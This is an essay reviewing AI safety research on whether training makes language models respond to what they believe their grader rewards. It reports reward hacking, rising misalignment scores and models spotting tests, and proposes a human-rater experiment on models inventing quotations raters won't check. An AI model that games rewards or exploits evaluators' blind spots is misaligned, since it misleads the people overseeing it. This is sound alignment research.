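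The model instead became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Across separate training runs, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Telling the model in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable did prevent the problem. A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning, did influence what a cheating model learned. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than they override old ones.

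This is less of a problem for the experiments on programming style, because a model is unlikely to have firm beliefs about whether OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. It matters more for honesty, because a model may already associate its developer with honesty and its grader with finished tasks. But Jose and Stastny found the failure in what the model learned from later rewards, and Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour without any such training. The large gap at the late checkpoint shows that the documents changed the model's behaviour. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what its grader rewards or that the model failed to recall the documents. The team had to revise its method many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model would not be reassuring.

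A model might also notice that someone has planted the belief. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 samples for written suspicions of this and found only one, from a model that Redwood had trained to cheat. A more capable model might detect false beliefs more easily, or suspect them without writing it down.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, stating each authority's preference in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader's preference, but the shift didn't grow during training, and on many comparisons it shrank. In a few samples, models recognised the conflict as a test and deliberately chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would have made its shift smaller.

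These are good reasons to distrust the prompt method. The team also argues that this method must be wrong because its results contradict both the expected increase in reward-seeking and the results of the document method. That argument is weaker, since the disagreement could equally count against the document method. Both methods recovered preferences that the researchers had planted, so that check doesn't show which is more reliable. The larger gaps in Redwood's models are better support for the document method, but they don't confirm the trend in o3 because they come from different models.

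All the o3 checkpoints came from a single training run and had received no safety training. The results show that training for capabilities can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader prefers, but they don't show how much of this responsiveness remained when OpenAI released o3.

### The missing experiment on human raters

The graders in these experiments are automated. The closest equivalent to human raters is the developers who use language models, and the o3 checkpoints showed no clear increase in siding with them over OpenAI's leadership. This is little evidence about training on human ratings, since the o3 run did not test such training. A preference for a programming style also doesn't require anyone to overlook a mistake.

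An equivalent experiment for human feedback would change what a model believes its raters miss. Suppose a model must answer questions about long reports, quoting the text and doing some arithmetic, and the questions are hard enough that it often fails. Researchers would train two copies on different documents:

- In the first set, the people whose ratings train the model check its arithmetic but never look up its quotations. A separate team of fact-checkers, whose findings don't affect the ratings, does the opposite.
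- In the second set, the raters look up quotations but never check arithmetic, and the fact-checkers again do the opposite.

If raters never look up quotations and there are no fact-checkers, a model might infer that quotations don't matter to anyone. The fact-checkers guard against this belief transfer by ensuring that someone cares about each kind of mistake in both copies. The copies then differ only in how each kind of mistake affects the rating.

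The measure would be the log-odds that the first copy invents a quotation minus the log-odds that the second does. A model that invents quotations out of habit should do so equally often in both copies, however convincing the quotations are. If it invented them in 30% of answers when it believed raters wouldn't check, and in 10% when it believed they would, the difference would be 1.35. Arithmetic errors should then show the opposite pattern.

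Researchers would run the experiment on copies of the model from before and after training on human ratings. If the gap grew after training, that would suggest the training had taught the model to take its raters' weaknesses into account. Researchers would also need to show the answers to real people working under the conditions described in the documents. If these people accepted more wrong answers from the copy with the correct belief about them, the model would be using that belief to mislead its evaluators, at least in effect. To establish deception, researchers would also need evidence that the model internally represented the quotations as invented.

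There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, and the follow-up post doesn't include one among its 11 problems. Marks and colleagues came closest, because they used reward models in place of human raters. But the model they trained learned about the reward models' biases from documents written for that purpose, and it was deliberately rewarded for exploiting them.
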